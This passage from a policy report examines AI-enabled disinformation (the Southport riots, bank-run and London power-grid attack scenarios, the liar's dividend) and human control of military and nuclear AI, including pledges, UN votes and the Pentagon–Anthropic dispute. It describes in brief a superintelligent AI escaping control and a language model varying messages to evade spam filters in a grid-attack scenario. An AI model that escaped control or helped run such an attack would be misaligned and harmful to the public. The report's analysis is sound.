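Detectors also raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare, as any screening system does. If 5 of every 100 videos are fake and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the real videos, about two-thirds of the videos it flags will be real.

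A crisis can last longer if people dismiss a genuine conciliatory message from a rival government as fake. If a leader apologises on video for an accidental strike, or orders troops to stop firing, people on the other side may not believe the recording is real. Their own government can confirm the message through diplomats, but fighting may continue in the meantime, and angry citizens may still refuse to believe it.

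Calling a real attack fake could sometimes make war less likely. A government that wants to avoid retaliating could tell its public that genuine footage of the damage was made with AI. That would ease the pressure to strike back, at least until people learned of the deaths.

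## Whether disinformation can destabilise a society

False information can also harm a country from within, without a foreign crisis. A rumour can start a riot or drain a bank of deposits within days. Other harm, such as the loss of trust in institutions, builds up over years. The evidence about sudden harm is better because investigators can trace it through dates and posts.

### The riots after the Southport killings

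On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old named Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He killed three girls and injured ten other people. Within hours, social media posts claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". Rudakubana was born in Wales. Over the following days, rioters across the country attacked mosques and migrants.

False or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million impressions on X by 9 August, according to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. X listed the false name among its trending topics, and TikTok suggested it as a search. The committee reports that people saw the name 420,000 times. It also cites a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people, but that figure counts all the followers of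 every account and page where the name appeared.

The evidence that AI mattered is thin. An oversight board found that Meta had left up two hateful images of Muslims that were probably AI-generated. One analyst thought that Channel3Now, a website that published the false name, was using AI to gather its stories because it mixed the name with genuine police statements, but a careless human editor could have done the same. The central false claim consisted of only a name and a label, which anyone could have typed in seconds without AI.

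The MPs were more worried about the next crisis. Witnesses told them that someone could build an AI-powered influence system for as little as $400, and that a simple script could produce 1,000 versions of a false message.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, said that "dangerous fictions" about the Southport killer helped spark the riots, according to PoliticsHome's *More Southport-style attacks without action on misinformation, warns committee*. The committee reached a similar conclusion about online activity in general, though some of its witnesses warned against blaming social media alone.

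The order of events suggests that the lie helped start the violence but did not keep it going. The first riot broke out in Southport on 30 July, while the false name was circulating and the law limited what police could say about a suspect under 18. A judge let the press name Rudakubana on 1 August, yet some of the worst violence came that weekend. By then people were organising through Telegram and WhatsApp groups, and many of them were angry about immigration regardless of who the killer was.

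### Rumours and bank runs

A false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail. Banks lend out much of the money that customers deposit, so even a sound bank can run out of cash if enough customers withdraw at once. Anyone who expects this has a reason to withdraw first.

In 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew 42 billion dollars in 24 hours. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) reports that banks and regulators are increasingly worried about social media's role in such runs. The study, by the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, describes an attacker who uses AI to create fake news stories about unsafe deposits, or memes that joke about a bank's security, and spreads them through paid adverts.

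The researchers polled 500 UK residents about such material. After seeing it, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. The researchers projected from these answers that 1,000 adverts could prompt at least 405 people to act, and that every £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

The projection is stated with far too much confidence. People in a poll have to look at the material, whereas most people scroll past an advert, and it is easier to say you would move money than to move it. If the £10 pays for the 1,000 adverts, as the two figures suggest, the projection requires about 40% of the people shown an advert to move about £2,500 each. These figures also don't show whether AI-made stories work better than a rumour written by a person.

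The attack would still be cheap if only 1% as many people moved their money, because £10 of advertising would shift £10,000. A bank with £1.5 billion in ready cash would run out after £1.5 million of advertising, which a hostile state could easily afford. But the attack would work only if about 600,000 customers withdrew their money before the bank could reassure them or borrow from the central bank.

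Silicon Valley Bank is also a poor precedent for a run based on a lie. It had lost heavily on its bonds, and most of its deposits were above the American deposit insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money. Households with fully insured savings have much less reason to panic. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) classes the scenario as a hazard rather than an incident, because no run took place.

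### A fake discount and London's power grid

*How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2020) examines whether an attacker could black out a city without touching its equipment or hacking its computers. In the scenario, the attacker sends households a message offering half-price electricity from 8 to 10 pm, when demand is already high. People who believe it charge their electric cars and run their appliances at the same time. Overloaded power lines then shut off automatically, cutting power to the homes they supply.

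The researchers simulated this on a model of Greater London's grid. If 20% of households had electric cars and 17% of consumers followed the message, 35.4% of consumers would lose power. This assumes a heavily loaded grid in which no line can carry more than 10% above its usual peak. The share losing power falls to 5.9% with a 15% margin and to 1.4% with a 20% margin.

The result therefore depends mostly on how much spare capacity the grid has. In the model, a 5% response would have brought down London's whole grid if it had not been upgraded between 2020 and 2025. If the grid had been ready in 2025 for the electric cars expected by 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would have lost power, even with everyone responding.

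To estimate how many people would respond, Raman and colleagues showed the message to 5,124 people recruited online, who rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to act on it and to forward it. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities in three ways. A rating of 5 became a 50% chance under the most generous conversion and 12.5% under the most cautious. The researchers then simulated recipients forwarding the message once to up to three friends.

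If the attacker first messaged 30% of the population, between 9.4% and 26.8% of people would respond. If 15% of households owned electric cars, this would leave between 5.6% and 100% of residents without power. These results show that the attack is possible on a strained grid, but the range is so wide that it gives almost no idea of how well the attack would work.

The attack does not require AI, though a language model could vary the wording of the messages to get past spam filters. The attacker would still have to send nearly three million messages without the power company noticing and warning its customers. The blackout would probably also be short, because the lines switch off before they are damaged. For comparison, the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid cut off power to 230,000 people for several hours.

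### Real evidence that people dismiss

Disinformation can harm a society slowly even if nobody believes a particular lie. Guilty people can dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend".

In Gabon, the claim that a video of the president in apparent good health was a deepfake helped spur soldiers to attempt a coup, which failed, according to *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* describes a similar claim in court, where a lawyer for Guy Reffitt, a defendant in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, called the prosecution's evidence deepfaked. The jury convicted Reffitt.

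Schiff and colleagues tested the tactic in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none still in office or running for it. Some participants then read a false denial that the researchers had written. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. A control group read no response.

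Two of the experiments used both written reports and videos of the same scandals. The table shows how much each denial raised support for the politician, in standard deviations. Psychologists usually regard 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

| Denial | Written report, 2021 | Written report, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
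| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

For written reports in 2021, the denials cut the share of people who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Claiming that a report was fake also helped the politician more than apologising did. Against video, the denials failed in three of four tests. The exception was in the later experiment, just after the 2022 American elections. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the denial worked then because partisan feeling was stronger or because more people had heard of deepfakes. The share who had not heard of them fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments.

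This resistance may not last. Both experiments predate the cheap, realistic video generators that anyone can now use, and voters who have seen many convincing fakes may find it easier to doubt a real recording. But two experiments are too few to show a trend, and nobody knows what results the same test would give today.

The denials generally did not reduce trust in the media, though the researchers had expected them to. They also did not consistently make people less likely to believe the scandal. Some participants may have wanted a reason to keep supporting a politician they liked. The finding on trust is reassuring about a single denial, but it is weak evidence about the effect of hearing hundreds of them over ten years.

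### Can small harms add up to a catastrophe?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks they can. Her subject is existential risk, which sets a higher bar than global catastrophe because it means human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause one:

- **Decisive risk** is the chance of a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent AI system that escapes control.
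- **Accumulative risk** is the chance that many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until some further shock causes a collapse it can't reverse.

Kasirzadeh treats the economy, politics and the military as parts of one connected system, in which a disturbance in one part spreads to the others and feedback can make it larger. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, which it then answers with more surveillance. Once the system is fragile, a shock it would earlier have survived can bring it down. She illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

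The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* also compares AI to nuclear war, arguing that AI's dangers are more like the uncertain, spreading effects of a nuclear winter than the immediate destruction of the bombs.

Harm accumulates when disruptions damage a society faster than it can repair itself. For example, a society that can absorb a shock of size 100 might lose 5 points of this capacity each year to disruptions and regain 4 through repairs such as better laws and more careful readers. After 50 years, it could absorb only 50, so a shock of 60 that it would once have survived would break it. If repairs restored all 5 points, its capacity would stay at 100.

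Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility grows overall. Her hypothesis describes a danger that people who watch only for sudden events would miss, but it gives no way to judge how likely that danger is, because she estimates neither the rate of repair nor the critical threshold. Disinformation is also only one part of her scenario, and it might be much less dangerous without the unemployment and the cyberattacks.

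### Distrust during another emergency

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors make the more modest claim that a democracy needs reliable information to act together in a crisis. They call the protection of that information "epistemic security". A society that has lost it may survive in normal times but respond badly to a pandemic.

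A simple epidemic model shows how a moderate loss of trust can have a very large effect. Suppose each patient infects three others when nobody is immune, and a vaccine works perfectly. If 80% of people accept the vaccine, each patient infects 0.6 others on average (3 × 0.2) and the outbreak dies out. If distrust cuts acceptance by a quarter, to 60%, each patient infects 1.2 others (3 × 0.4) and the outbreak grows.

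During the COVID-19 pandemic, false claims about cures, face coverings and the origin of the virus made a united public response harder, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*. Most of these claims spread before AI text generators were widely available, so they do not show how much AI adds to the problem.

Most of the evidence for the wider argument comes from workshops in which experts worked through imagined crises. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) applies the same argument to a period of realistic fakes and falling trust in government and the news. Its crises are also hypothetical (Tech Policy Press, *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*). Such exercises are good at finding weak points, but the experts decide in advance that the information will fail.

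More trust is not always better, either. In an article that Drollette quotes, Lisa Fazio argues that conspiracy theorists now run the American health department and spread misinformation from it. If she is right, a citizen who distrusts that department's advice is better informed than one who follows it. Trust protects a society only when people place it in sources that deserve it, and that is harder to measure than trust in general.

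### The case that the fears are overblown

The best-known sceptical reply is *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), in which Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier examine three common fears about generative AI.

AI can greatly increase the supply of misinformation, but there was already more than anyone could read. Sceptics argue that demand, rather than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out because it fits what they already think.

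More realistic fakes may not help propagandists much, since crude ones already convince people who want to believe them. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* adds that polish can make propaganda less effective, because a rough video may look more authentic.

AI can tailor messages to individual readers, but it does little to improve the data and advertising systems needed to deliver them. Most recipients would ignore the messages anyway.

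Simon and Altay have since applied the argument to elections in *Generative AI and elections*. They still judge current concerns overblown on the available evidence, and tell readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

Much of the later evidence supports their argument. In large experiments, tailoring messages to the recipient made them little more persuasive, and most of the AI-assisted operations that developers caught found few readers. The Southport lie also fits the argument, since it was crude, needed no AI and spread among people who were ready to believe it. The main evidence against the argument is that conversations with chatbots persuade people more than fixed messages do, though few people have such conversations with a propagandist's chatbot.

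But the sceptics' evidence is mostly about average effects on opinion, and a riot does not require a change in the average. In a country with 50 million adults, a rumour that moves one adult in 10,000 to violence produces 5,000 rioters, too few to show up in a national opinion poll. The sceptics' argument is also weaker against the liar's dividend, which depends on people knowing that good fakes exist, not on a fake persuading anyone.

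Slow harm is difficult to detect. If AI reduced trust in the news by half a percentage point a year, yearly polls of 1,000 people would take about nine years to show a clear drop, because the margin of error on the difference between two such polls is more than 4 points. Even then, the polls would not show whether AI was the cause, because local newspapers closed and political parties grew further apart over the same period, and distrust itself drives people towards unreliable sources. A better study would compare similar places that AI-made falsehoods reached at different times, but such falsehoods spread almost everywhere at once.

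### Does either kind of harm reach the threshold?

None of the sudden harms comes near a million deaths. The 2024 riots are not known to have killed anyone. A blackout across London would endanger people who depend on medical equipment, but power would probably return long before deaths approached even the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe. A bank run destroys wealth, and governments have ways to stop it from spreading.

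The worst modern example of incitement is Rwanda in 1994, where radio broadcasts urged listeners to kill Tutsi during a genocide in which at least half a million people died. Incitement can contribute to killing on this scale, but the genocide also required a government, an army and militias that wanted it. It took place in one country, so it would not meet a definition of catastrophe that requires deaths in several regions of the world.

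Disinformation that slowly erodes trust could contribute to a global catastrophe by making another disaster worse. COVID-19 caused well over ten million deaths by most estimates. If distrust raised the toll of a similar pandemic by a tenth, it would add more than a million deaths, although the virus would be the direct cause. AI would be responsible for only some of those deaths, and nobody can yet say how many.

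The effect would vary greatly between emergencies. A pandemic response depends on the daily choices of millions of people, so widespread distrust can make it fail even when leaders know what to do. In a nuclear crisis, a few officials decide within minutes, and public distrust matters mainly because it limits the compromises they feel able to make.

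## Commitments and laws on human control of military AI

The decision whether to use nuclear weapons is the easiest one in war to reserve for humans, because only a few people make it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised to do so. Governments have agreed on far less about the software that finds targets and writes reports, and they have no treaty on autonomous weapons.

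### The seven nuclear pledges

The pledges differ in how much of the decision they cover. The table follows the wording collected in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group.

| State | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (May 2026) | Advice and launch |
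| Britain, France | Human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Advice and launch |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |
| China | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (November 2024) | The decision |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | The decision |
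| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions on nuclear use | The decision, plus advice in a 2024 summit text that it endorsed |

The American, British and French promise of human control includes the word "informing", so it covers the work that leads up to a nuclear launch order as well as the order itself. The three governments used this wording in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they agreed to the narrower wording in China's row of the table.

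American law is even narrower. In the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. AI could interpret the warning data and draft the president's options without conflicting with that principle, as long as people carried out the order.

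India repeated its position at the UN in October 2026. According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), it also offered to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal agreement. The human-control pledges are unilateral or joint statements, so a government could drop one without breaking a treaty. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one.

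### What a promise about launch leaves open

According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, people in nuclear command have traditionally checked and analysed the information that the systems supplied, dealt with technical faults, and decided whether to launch. A state that promises human control only over the launch decision could hand most of the checking and analysis to software without breaking its promise.

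American forces are interested in that kind of work. War on the Rocks reports that General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, pointed to AI's potential to automate data collection and speed up processing. In September 2026, according to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project would take the launch decision away from the president.

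Another gap arises when software writes the options. If it drafts four responses to an attack and all four use force, the president still chooses among them but may never learn that a fifth was possible. Kimball warns that menus generated by algorithms may neglect creative solutions. The fixed answers in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark could similarly exclude what a model would otherwise recommend, so they reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. A planning staff could do the same before showing a list to a leader.

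Even the broader pledge is unclear about what counts as involvement. Suppose a program combines readings from several sensors into one assessment, and an officer who cannot examine the calculation forwards it to the president. The government could truthfully say it had kept the pledge, because a human took part in informing the decision. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or the meaning of "human control" and "human in the loop". The major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice, according to the Arms Control Association's factsheet.

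A promise about launch also covers little of what happens afterwards. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* recommends that nuclear powers agree on the risks of placing nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. For example, a person could order the departure of Russia's Poseidon, a torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, but software would have to steer it for the rest of a long voyage.

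The promise also does not cover conventional weapons that threaten nuclear ones. The Arms Control Association argues in its *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* that swarms able to find hidden submarines or mobile missiles could lead the country that owns those weapons to raise its alert level in a crisis. This could happen even if humans made every launch decision.

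### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against it, although all four had pledged human control. Israel and North Korea also voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) points out that none of the nuclear-weapon states supported the resolution.

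The resolution's scope may explain part of this. In its third paragraph, the UN General Assembly (2025) stresses an urgent need for measures to maintain human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems. These systems include warning software and data links, which governments guard closely. The same sentence mentions the eventual total elimination of nuclear weapons, a goal that nuclear powers rarely want to discuss on other states' terms.

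ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. Mennesson and Harjani are somewhat more hopeful because the resolution gives states a regular place to discuss the subject. Progress has been slow so far. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the December 2026 meeting where the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

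Other resolutions have won larger majorities. In the table, "committee" means the Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament drafts before the full Assembly does. The figures for 2026 come from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The rest come from the UN reports *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

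| Vote | For | Against | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | India, Russia |
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
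| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The number of supporters stayed almost the same, but the group of opponents changed. The United States was not among them in 2023 or 2024 but has since joined them, while India has left the opponents on autonomous weapons. General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so 163 votes can show that a few states are isolated but can't restrain those states.

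### Voluntary rules and the REAIM summits

The United States once led the effort to write common rules. In February 2023 it proposed a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines. The first version included a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, but the text that governments have endorsed since November 2023 omits it. That text asks states to test their systems, train the people who use them to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Nearly 60 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

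The United States presented the declaration at the first summit in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea began.

| Summit | Text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A general call to action | About 60 governments, including China and the United States |
| Seoul, September 2024 | "Blueprint for Action", with a passage on human control of nuclear weapons | About 60, including Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States, but not China |
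| A Coruña, February 2026 | Practical steps to carry out the earlier texts | 35 of the 85 governments present, without China or the United States |

The texts became more specific over the series, and the two countries most important to military AI dropped out. Specific promises are probably harder for governments to accept, but politics also changed. The US administration that took office in 2025 has been wary of international rules on AI in general.

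The UN has started a slower process with wider membership. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes an informal exchange in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, the first on military AI under UN auspices. It followed the secretary-general's first report on military AI, published in 2025 (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). The UN talks cover decision-support systems, which the older negotiations on autonomous weapons mostly leave out.

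### The autonomous-weapons talks

Those negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support.

In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules should be legally binding. The head of the Stop Killer Robots coalition accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The question of legal force then went to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

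CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open treaty negotiations. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and that diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words. Three years earlier, Russia had opposed a General Assembly resolution, saying it undermined the work in Geneva.

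The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. A mandate to draft goes further than a mandate to discuss, but Russia or the United States can still block the result in 2028.

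Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and most of the world joined. China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties. In 2025 several European states that border Russia began to leave the mine treaty because they wanted mines for defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons could put pressure on states outside it, but members might also leave it when they felt threatened.

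### Would a treaty make escalation less likely?

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The humanitarian case for a treaty starts from this uncertainty. The laws of war require an attacker to tell civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, and those judgements are hard to make about an unknown target. The UN human rights office also fears that such weapons will reach armed groups and criminals.

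The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and would keep these weapons away from places where civilians gather. Another argument for acting early is that rules are easier to agree on before every army depends on a weapon, and activists told CNA that armies have used autonomous weapons only in isolated cases. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

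Opponents reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, and that a commander who sends a machine remains responsible for what it does. They also argue that accurate software might spare civilians whom a tired soldier would hit, and that a ban would bind honest states while others cheated. Russia also told the UN in 2024 that terms such as "meaningful human control" have no clear definition in international law. That is true, and SIPRI's researchers make a similar complaint, but governments could agree on a definition in the negotiations that Russia has helped to delay.

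A ban on weapons that target people would do little to prevent an accidental war, because the clash between two armed states that is most likely to escalate starts with machines firing at machines. In the imagined fight between two drone fleets in a strait, neither side's software was targeting people when the shooting began. The proposed restrictions would suit that case better, because limiting what weapons can target and where they operate could have kept the shooting between machines.

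The software on the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia had apparently selected propane tanks as its target, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might not have covered the strike. A rule against using autonomous weapons in cities would have covered it.

### What national rules require

States have not agreed on a treaty, so each armed force sets its own limits. The best known are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon deliberately chose "judgment" over "control", because a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each shot.

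The directive therefore bans no category of autonomous weapon. Senior officials must review most new ones twice, before development and before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt its operator for further instructions. Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

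Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires his department to field leading commercial models within 30 days of their public release. It treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning software that does not do quite what its users want. Testers can put thousands of automated questions to a model in 30 days, but they cannot learn in that time how officers treat its advice after months without a visible error.

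Other governments have principles that resemble the American ones:

- China wrote in a November 2025 white paper that humans must bear "ultimate responsibility" and keep weapons under control. In the Geneva talks, however, it has proposed banning only a narrow class of lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they start. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside that class.
- Britain promised in 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons whatever AI it uses. For other weapons it requires human involvement suited to the context, and says that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous ones.
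- NATO adopted six principles in 2021, including reliability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. They guide its members, but each member decides how to apply them.

Russia has objected to the terms "reliability" and "traceability" in international agreements, which suggests that NATO's principles would be hard to turn into rules that Russia also accepts.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

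Companies can impose limits through their contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In his strategy, Hegseth then told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and in February 2026 he gave the company a deadline to accept that wording.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the military six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

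Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, while it heard the case. By then American forces had used Claude in the war against Iran, which began the day after Trump's order.

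The Pentagon argued that an elected government and its laws should decide how soldiers use a tool, and that a commander in an emergency cannot depend on a supplier's permission. Anthropic answered that current models are not reliable enough to select targets without a person involved, that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, and that a company may refuse to sell its products for these uses.

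The Pentagon's argument is strongest on who should decide the rules of a war, since few people would want a company to rewrite them through its terms of service. But allowing "any lawful use" restricts the military only as far as the law does, and American law does not ban autonomous weapons. Limits set by suppliers are also fragile, because the Pentagon can switch to another supplier. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that limits should come from law rather than from the Pentagon or Silicon Valley, and it supports legislation by Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, to impose oversight on military AI.

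Anthropic's two restrictions, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, also would not have covered the use of AI behind the false report about a Chinese ship, because they do not apply to an analyst asking a chatbot to interpret intelligence.

### What real control takes

A person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack until that person selects the target and authorises the strike. If the person is too busy or confused to act, the attack does not happen. When a supervisor is only "on the loop", the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor stops it. But an officer in the loop still has very little control if the job consists of pressing "approve". Four conditions make the approval meaningful.

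If a careful check takes half an hour, checking the 1,000 or more targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war against Iran would take at least 500 hours. Finishing within a day would require about 21 people working at any given time, or 63 across three shifts. Targeting software can free far more staff than that, so a shortage of checkers would result from a staffing decision.

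**Information.** The officer needs the original image or intercept, its date, and a clear label on anything AI wrote. Commanders nearly boarded the Chinese ship because they had none of this. A confidence score alone is a poor substitute, since the score and the target may both come from one old database entry.

In training, officers have to practise spotting AI advice that looks right but is wrong. Airports do something similar when they insert fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. In an exercise, a command could add 50 known errors to a list of 1,000 targets. If reviewers rejected only 20 of those errors, the command would know that its human check catches about 40% of such mistakes.

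An officer with the authority to refuse a target may still approve it if he or she has to defend each refusal in writing but can approve with a click. Commanders can make both take the same effort, and can protect people who stop an attack that later proves justified. They also have to examine their own instructions, such as the confidence score at which staff may accept a target.

A ship's crew cannot approve every shot during a missile attack, so some proposals require more senior approval for decisions with more serious consequences. Under this layered authorisation, software could fire at an incoming missile, an officer would have to approve an attack on a crewed ship, and a political leader would have to approve an attack on forces with a nuclear role. Human approval would then delay only decisions that can wait. Layering also uses senior people's judgement where it is most useful, since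 a general has no special skill at recognising a missile but may know how a rival government would react.

Testing before use should match this structure. For language models, Jensen and colleagues recommend changing the countries involved, examining related subjects separately, and repeating each question with the answers shuffled. For autonomous weapons, testers need opponents that behave unexpectedly.

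Kimball proposes that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. For example, targeting software could block any strike on a launcher that might carry nuclear missiles until a senior officer approved it. A state can install this without other states' agreement, and it addresses the risk that an army destroys nuclear weapons by mistake in a conventional war. The software would still need to recognise the launcher, which is difficult when a state uses the same vehicles for conventional and nuclear missiles, and a rival has little reason to provide a list of its nuclear launchers.

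## Crisis channels, confidence-building and verification

Rival states can make an unintended war less likely without signing a treaty by using confidence-building measures. These are steps that lower the chance of rivals misreading each other, such as advance notice of a test, a hotline or a code of conduct. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think it may be too early for agreed limits on military AI because governments are still deciding how they want to use it. Confidence-building measures can come first because they rely on openness and cooperation and don't restrict either side's weapons.

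### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and some crews practised attacks on the ships they were following. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which told captains how to behave:

- Stay far enough away from the other side's ships to avoid a collision.
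- Do not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at them.
- Use agreed signals to announce manoeuvres.
- Give three to five days' warning of any activity on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft.

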